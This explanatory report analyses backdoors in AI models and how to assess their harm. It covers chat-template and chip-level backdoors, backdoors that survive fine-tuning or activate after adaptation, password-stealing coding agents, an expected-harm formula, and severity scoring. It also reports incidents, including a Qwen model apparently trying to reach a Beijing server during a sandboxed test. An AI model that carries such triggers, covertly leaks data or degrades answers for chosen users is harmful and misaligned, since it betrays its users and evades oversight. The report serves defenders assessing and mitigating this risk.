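A tester who stopped after three passes would have concluded that the backdoor was almost permanent, but four more passes nearly removed it. The model also lost 9.1 points on MMLU-Pro. That is a large drop, but removing the backdoor may not have caused it. More than half of the loss came in the first three passes, when the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. A clean model might have lost as much over the same seven passes, in which case better safety data could reduce the loss.

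### Backdoors in chat templates and chips

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it may not affect a backdoor stored elsewhere. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the template that software wraps around each user message. When the message contained the trigger, the template added a hidden instruction to give wrong answers. Across eighteen models with untouched weights, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%.

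The template sits in the same file as the weights, and the software runs it every time someone uses the model. The backdoor therefore survives restarts and is present in every copy of the file. A developer who retrains the weights but keeps the template also keeps the hidden instruction.

How well the instruction works still depends on the weights, because the model has to follow it. In one set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's rate, so tests after each stage have to use the finished product's template.

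This backdoor is also unusually easy to remove, since the owner only has to restore the original template. In April 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 1.8 million files in the affected format, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so comparing a download's template with a list of known ones should be practical. The site's own security scans missed the altered templates.

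*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor split between a model and the chip that runs it. The attacker, who has access to the chip's design or manufacture, alters at most three of the model's neurons so that the trigger gives them unusually high values. One small circuit on the chip detects those values, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The altered model put at most 0.6% of triggered pictures in that class on an ordinary computer, but the simplest version of the attack put all of them there on the altered chip.

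According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, fine-tuning and pruning (deleting weights or neurons that seem to matter little) left the attack at full strength. In one test, the backdoor survived even though the defender had real triggered pictures to train on. The model by itself classifies those pictures correctly, so training has no mistake to correct.

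A tester who never runs the model on the finished device would measure an attack success rate (ASR) near zero at every stage. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that defenders should check the manufactured chip for added circuits and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

### A backdoor that appears only after adaptation

With *BadBone*, further training activates the backdoor. The attacker plants it in the weights of an image model, which the victim then downloads and adapts by prompt learning. Prompt learning leaves the weights unchanged and instead trains a border of coloured pixels, which the victim adds to every picture so that the model can do a new task. The attacker has no control over the border.

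The ASR of 0.10% before adaptation and the nearly 99% after it come from different tasks. The researchers measured the first on the model's original task, which has 1,000 classes, so a random guess would also pick the attacker's class 0.10% of the time. They measured the second on a new task with ten classes, where one backdoored model put 98.7% of triggered pictures in the attacker's class and a clean model adapted the same way put 12.4% there. The backdoor is real, but dividing the later ASR by the earlier one would give a meaningless persistence of almost 1,000. Testers should report the ASR at each stage, with its own control, instead of a single ratio.

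A customer might be pleased with this model's accuracy on the new task, which was 91.0%, compared with 51.6% for the clean model. It did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Its accuracy on the original task was 72.0% instead of 76.2%, which a customer could notice by checking the published figure.

The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. When the researchers prepared the attack with a different collection of similar photographs, it succeeded 97.6% of the time. When they used pictures of faces, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of clean pictures correctly, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Help Net Security adds that the attack depends on prompt learning and on the provider's recommended way of matching old classes to new ones, and that nobody has recorded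 it outside the laboratory.

### What downstream models inherit

When a developer builds a new model from a backdoored one, the new model starts with the altered weights. An exact copy inherits the whole backdoor, and a compressed copy may too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues rounded the weights of their backdoored models to four bits, a common way to make a model run on cheaper hardware. Afterwards, their own backdoor had an ASR of 99.5%, and a conventional backdoor had an ASR of 97.1%.

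Fine-tuned descendants may inherit much less of the backdoor, but their owners can't calculate how much by multiplying the effect of one round of training. SFT left the 7B coding agent with a fifth of its original ASR. A second round left 17% of the original ASR on the old data and 2% on new data, where multiplication would have predicted 4%. Each descendant therefore needs to be tested separately, with its own training and control.

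A descendant can also pass the backdoor on. If one company fine-tunes a backdoored model and another builds a product on the result, the second company may never learn where the weights came from. Fogel and colleagues point out that an altered template spreads the same way, because every application built on the file runs the template.

The attack in *HAMLOCK* adds circuits to a chip, so every device with that chip has them. The circuits rely on altered neurons in the model to signal that the trigger is present. Installing a different model might therefore leave the circuits with nothing to detect, unless the manufacturer also prepares each new model for the chip.

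### "Fine-tuning removes it" and "it can never be removed"

Modest retraining removes or nearly removes some backdoors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested several older attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same three passes of safety training that they used to test their own attack. The attack success rate of a conventional backdoor fell from 95.2% to zero, and that of another attack fell from 97.1% to 14.4%.

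Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and even a large fall in the attack success rate (ASR) can leave substantial risk. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the ASR of the ordinary backdoor in the 30B coding agent from 100% to 7%, but a thief who makes ten independent attempts still has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

The claim that a backdoor can never be removed usually rests on a test of one kind of training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a publicly released Mistral-7B model with a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor. Safety training lowered its attack success rate (ASR) only from 93.2% to 92.0%, in line with the original study. Pruning lowered it to zero, as did a defence that retrains the model to behave safely when its internal representations shift. The researchers' own backdoor had an ASR of 98.1% after pruning removed 30% of the weights and 0.9% after it removed half.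 But removing half also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.2% to 21.8%, so few owners would want to keep it.

Unlike the researchers in all these studies, a developer who downloads a model usually doesn't know the trigger. After SFT and RL, the ordinary and strengthened versions of the 7B coding agent each solved 27 of the 300 benchmark problems, and neither had a false trigger in 100 clean tests. The ordinary version had an ASR of 20% and the strengthened version 76%, but a developer who ran only the benchmark and clean tests would not have seen the difference.

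## Estimating total harm from these properties

The strengthened 7B coding agent has an attack success rate (ASR) of 76%, nearly four times the ordinary version's 20%. But it would probably do less than four times as much harm, because each activation also gives someone a chance to notice the theft and end the attack.

### Activations before discovery

The formula below takes four numbers and is a simple aid for comparing backdoors. It doesn't come from data on real attacks, and the inputs in the examples are invented.

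| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Activations per day across all systems that run the model, which is triggered inputs per day × attack success rate (ASR) |
| q | Chance that one activation leads someone to discover the backdoor |
| r | Chance per day that someone discovers it another way, such as through an audit |
| h | Average harm from one activation, in any unit |

On an average day, the activations add about a × q to the chance of discovery, so the total chance is r + aq. Something with a 1-in-50 chance of happening each day takes 50 days on average, so the backdoor lasts 1 / (r + aq) days on average. It activates a times on each of those days, which gives

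expected activations before discovery = a / (r + aq)

expected harm = h × a / (r + aq)

If activations are frequent and obvious, r + aq can be greater than 1. It is then the average number of discoveries there would be each day if the attack continued, rather than a probability, and the formula still works.

The formula holds only if activations and discoveries by other means happen independently and at steady average rates. Each activation must be equally likely to expose the backdoor, and the harm from separate activations must add up. The least realistic assumption is that the first discovery ends the attack everywhere at once.

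In the three cases below, r is 0.01, so each day there is a 1% chance that someone finds the backdoor without an activation revealing it. The loud failure could be a model that writes gibberish. The quiet degradation could be slightly worse advice, and the rare but severe case could be an agent that gives an attacker control of a company's systems.

| Case | a | q | h | Average time to discovery | Expected activations | Expected harm |
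|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud failure | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Quiet degradation | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 50 days | 500 | 50 |
| Rare but severe | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 95 days | 0.1 | 950 |

The quiet backdoor does 25 times as much total harm as the loud one, even though each activation does only a tenth as much. The severe backdoor does the most harm on average, although the chance that it activates at least once before someone finds it is only a / (a + r), or 9%.

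### What a lower success rate changes

If later training cuts each backdoor's ASR to a fifth, as it did with the ordinary 7B coding agent, a falls from 10 to 2 activations per day in the quiet case. The expected total falls only to a third, from 500 activations to about 167, because people have fewer activations to notice and so take 83 days to find the backdoor instead of 50.

| Case | Expected harm at first | With ASR cut to a fifth | With r raised to 0.1 instead |
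|---|---|---|---|
| Loud failure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quiet degradation | 50 | 17 | 9 |
| Rare but severe | 950 | 200 | 100 |

The lower attack success rate makes little difference to the harm from the loud failure, because people discover it after about two activations. It removes almost four-fifths of the harm in the severe case, where nearly all discoveries come from something other than an activation.

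The last column shows the effect of better inspection. Microsoft presented its February 2026 research as groundwork for a practical scanner that could check many open-weight models. A scanner that made discovery ten times as likely each day would prevent most of the harm from the quiet and severe backdoors, but almost none of the harm from the loud one.

The expected number of activations cannot exceed either 1/q or a/r, so an assessor who can estimate only some of the inputs may still be able to set an upper limit. For example, if about one victim in 200 would report the problem and each report led to the backdoor's discovery, the average would stay below 200 activations however high the ASR was.

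### A worst case beside the average

The severe attack would do 950 units of harm on average, but no single outcome is close to that figure. About 91% of such attacks would do no harm, and almost all the others would do 10,000 units. Harm varies less in the other two cases. At most one loud attack in twenty would do more than 5 units, and about one quiet attack in twenty would do more than 150.

The assessor should give the owner both the average and the worst-case loss, because an owner might survive a loss of 950 units but not one of 10,000. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far something threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, but they don't recommend an acceptable level because it depends so much on the application. The owner can use the two figures to decide what to accept.

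The estimate also needs a worst case because the assumptions behind the average can fail. Some harm can't be undone. For example, criminals may keep using leaked patient records for years after someone finds the backdoor. The assessor can assign a number to a death or a leaked medical history to make the arithmetic possible, but should also describe the loss in words.

Discovery doesn't always lead to removal. Suppose owners take 30 days after the discovery to replace the model everywhere. Each backdoor then activates another 300 times, which raises the loud one's harm from 2 units to 302 and the quiet one's from 50 to 80. So a backdoor that everyone notices does little harm only if people can stop using the model quickly, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

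News of the discovery may not spread either. If ten owners each have one activation a day and none tells the others, each has to discover the backdoor independently. With the same q and r for each owner, the loud backdoor activates about 20 times in total instead of 2, and the quiet one about 909 times instead of 500.

Successor models cause a similar problem, since withdrawing the original model doesn't affect models already built from it, so each one needs its own value of a. A new model may inherit less of a backdoor if its developer trains it only on the old model's answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the company CTGT built this way from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that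 the evidence showed they did. This is only weak evidence about backdoors, because the censorship had no secret trigger.

Failures that happen together can do more harm than the same number spread over time. A company can restore one deleted project folder from a backup while everyone else keeps working. If the backdoor triggers on a set date and ten thousand agents delete their folders on the same morning, there may not be enough people to repair the damage, and the first people to discover the attack will be too late to prevent the other deletions.

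An attacker can also save the trigger for one occasion. The activation rate is then zero until that day, and q has no effect because there are no activations to notice. If r is 0.01, the chance that the backdoor stays hidden for 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Suppose the attacker then triggers it once on each of 1,000 systems, with an ASR of 20% and a harm of 10 units per activation. The attack does about 2,000 units of harm in one day. Multiplying by 37% gives an average of about 730 units, but the assessor should report the 2,000 as well.

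### How existing severity scores treat a backdoor

Security teams already have a standard way to rate software flaws. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS, 2023), published by the security non-profit FIRST, scores flaws from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage a successful attack does, assuming a reasonable worst case. It rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, first for the system with the flaw and then for any other systems the attack reaches.

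Parts of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) suit backdoors well. Assessors have to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw, and a backdoor attacker knows the trigger. CVSS also rates harm to other systems separately, which matters for a coding agent because passwords stolen through it may open a company's servers. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, including the risk that an attack will injure people.

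The CVSS score does not account for the number of activations. FIRST lists the number of customers affected and the money lost as outside the scope of CVSS, and expects organisations to consider them separately. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, also advises against judging risk by the base score alone. It describes optional labels that CVSS 4.0 introduced, including one for whether a system can recover after an attack. That label would help identify irreversible harm, but none of these labels changes the score.

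OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of CVSS. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now in draft version 0.8, starts from the CVSS score C and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = ( C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T ) × M

F is the sum of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for factors such as how freely the agent acts without approval and how powerful its tools are. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if no attack is known. M ranges from 1 with weak protection to 0.67 with strong protection.

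OWASP lists backdoored third-party models among the supply-chain risks to agents. One of its scenarios is a downloaded coding model that inserts a security bypass when a certain phrase appears, but the supply-chain case it scores is a tampered software library that takes over the computer when the agent starts. With C = 9.3, F = 6.5, T = 0.97 and M = 1, that case scores 9.7. A backdoored model that gave an attacker the same control could get much the same score, no matter how often it activated.

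| Property of the backdoor | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per activation | Yes, in three levels | Yes, with an increase for the agent's powers |
| Attack success rate | Roughly, by asking whether the attack needs special conditions | Roughly, with an added factor for unpredictable behaviour |
| Number of triggered inputs | No | No |
| Chance that an activation exposes it | No | Partly, through a factor for poor records of the agent's decisions |
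| Survival through later training | No | No |
| Number of systems affected | No | No |

Persistence, one of the ten AIVSS factors, refers to the agent's memory between sessions, so a backdoor that survives retraining doesn't raise that factor's score.

AIVSS takes some account of quiet harm. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who gradually manipulates an assistant into giving inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. This attack scores 2.1 (low) under CVSS but 7.1 (high) under AIVSS. Most of the increase comes from features of the assistant, such as its long-term memory, so well-hidden and poorly hidden attacks could get similar increases.

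T can also make the score misleadingly low. If an assessor used 0.5 for the inaccurate assistant because nobody had reported such an attack, the score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7, which is only medium. But a backdoor may have gone unreported because the attacker hid it well, so OWASP's default of 0.97 is safer for a suspected backdoor.

Strong protection can lower an AIVSS score by at most a third, because OWASP assumes that no protection removes all the risk from an agent. OWASP calls this limit provisional, and it is too strict for some backdoors. For example, a backdoor that steals a password file has nothing to take if the company has removed all stored passwords from the computer where the agent runs.

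These scores help assessors decide what to fix first, but they don't measure total harm. OWASP warns that the gap between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same amount of damage as the gap between 9 and 10, and that users shouldn't average the scores. For the same reason, an assessor can't multiply a score by the number of activations to estimate total harm.

### The record of real incidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case in which a backdoor trained into a model's weights harmed anyone outside a test. Researchers have demonstrated many such backdoors, and criminals have spread malicious model files, but neither counts as a confirmed case of a backdoored model harming someone.

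The closest real case combines ordinary malware with an altered chat template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program at the end of the model files that could control Windows computers. They later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. A second campaign tried to hijack coding agents.

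Düzgün's title counts the downloads as victims, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the hidden program, and one person or an automated service may have downloaded the same file several times. In this campaign, real attackers did plant something first and activate it later, as in the case of the saved trigger. The scan looked for hidden programs and altered templates, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights and can't show how common such backdoors are.

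Protect AI reportedly found backdoors in the structure of models, which is evidence that people have distributed such backdoors, but not that the backdoors have hurt anyone. AISLE writes that the threat of models with hidden triggers "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a model that produced false statements, which researchers uploaded to a public site as a demonstration.

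Tests of Chinese models have produced suspicious results but have not established a backdoor. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports on more than 2,800 trials by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. The increase was largest for Qwen3-Coder, at about 130%. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models tested, one of which was American.

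The government persona had the same effect as a trigger, and the extra flaws would matter to a US agency whether or not anyone had intended them. But Booz Allen states that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment. Ordinary training could also have taught a model to associate certain users with certain kinds of code.

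Intent was just as hard to establish in October 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere tested a Qwen model from Alibaba. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that the model, when asked to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, tried to send placeholder text to a server in Beijing. The isolated test environment blocked the attempt. Outside researchers thought the model had probably learned during training to save files on Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards this behaviour in a follow-up test instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted. Semafor reports that US officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models could steal users' data, but that nobody has shown this with solid evidence.

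Companies have tried to slant the answers of AI assistants without using backdoors. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Microsoft examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to influence what assistants remember. Some told the assistant to treat a brand as a trusted source. These prompts don't change the model, but they show that ordinary businesses have a motive to slant answers covertly, as a backdoor could.

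The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare. A backdoor with a low q and a low r would leave little to report, and a victim who found stolen passwords might never trace the theft to a model. Companies may also keep incidents private. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that no comprehensive US federal rule guarantees public disclosure either. So an assessor can't estimate q or r from the record of confirmed cases, and has to try a range of values.

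### An assessment form for a coding agent

The form below describes an invented company whose 1,000 developers use a coding agent built on a third-party model. The test results come from the ordinary 7B password-stealing model built by Zhan and colleagues, and the other inputs are invented.

With these inputs, the agent steals about 22 password files before anyone discovers the backdoor. With the strengthened version, which has an ASR of 76%, it would steal about 38. That is only 1.7 times as many files, although the ASR is 3.8 times as high.

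The position of the comment could matter more. When it appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the ordinary backdoor's ASR was only 2%, which would reduce the thefts to about 4. An assessor therefore needs to know at what point in a task the company's agents would encounter the comment.

False triggers are the largest gap in the test results. A false trigger rate of 0.1%, which 100 clean tests can't rule out, would cause 20 extra thefts a day at this company. Someone would then discover the backdoor in two or three days on average, after about 49 thefts instead of 22.

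| Item | Entry for this agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | 7B coding agent, after the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Tested model |
| Attacker's objective | Obtain the developer's stored passwords and keys | Stated in the study |
| Rule for success | The agent issues the upload command | Tested; whether the upload would work was not |
| Triggered inputs | Tasks in which the agent reads the comment; the attacker places it in shared code | 2 of 20,000 tasks a day, invented |
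| ASR at release | 100% | Measured |
| ASR in the finished agent | 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29% | Measured in 100 tests |
| FTR | No false triggers in 100 tests, so up to 3% is possible | Measured; too few tests |
| Activations per day, a | 2 × 20% = 0.4 | Calculated |
| Chance that one activation exposes it, q | 2%, because few developers read every command | Invented |
| Daily chance of other discovery, r | 1% | Invented |
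| Harm per activation, h | $10,000 to replace passwords and investigate | Invented |
| Average before discovery | 0.4 / (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 22 thefts in 56 days, or about $220,000 | Calculated |
| Added during two weeks of removal | 6 thefts, or about $56,000 | Calculated |
| Worst case | The attacker waits, then puts the comment in code that all 1,000 agents read once on the same day: 200 thefts, or $2 million | Calculated |
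| Harm that can't be undone | A stolen password opens customer databases, and the attacker copies them | Not included in the dollar figures |
| Other systems at risk | Every product built on the same original model, each with its own ASR | Unknown; ask the supplier |
| First action | Remove stored passwords from the agent's computer and block uploads to unknown addresses | Lowers h whether or not the backdoor exists |
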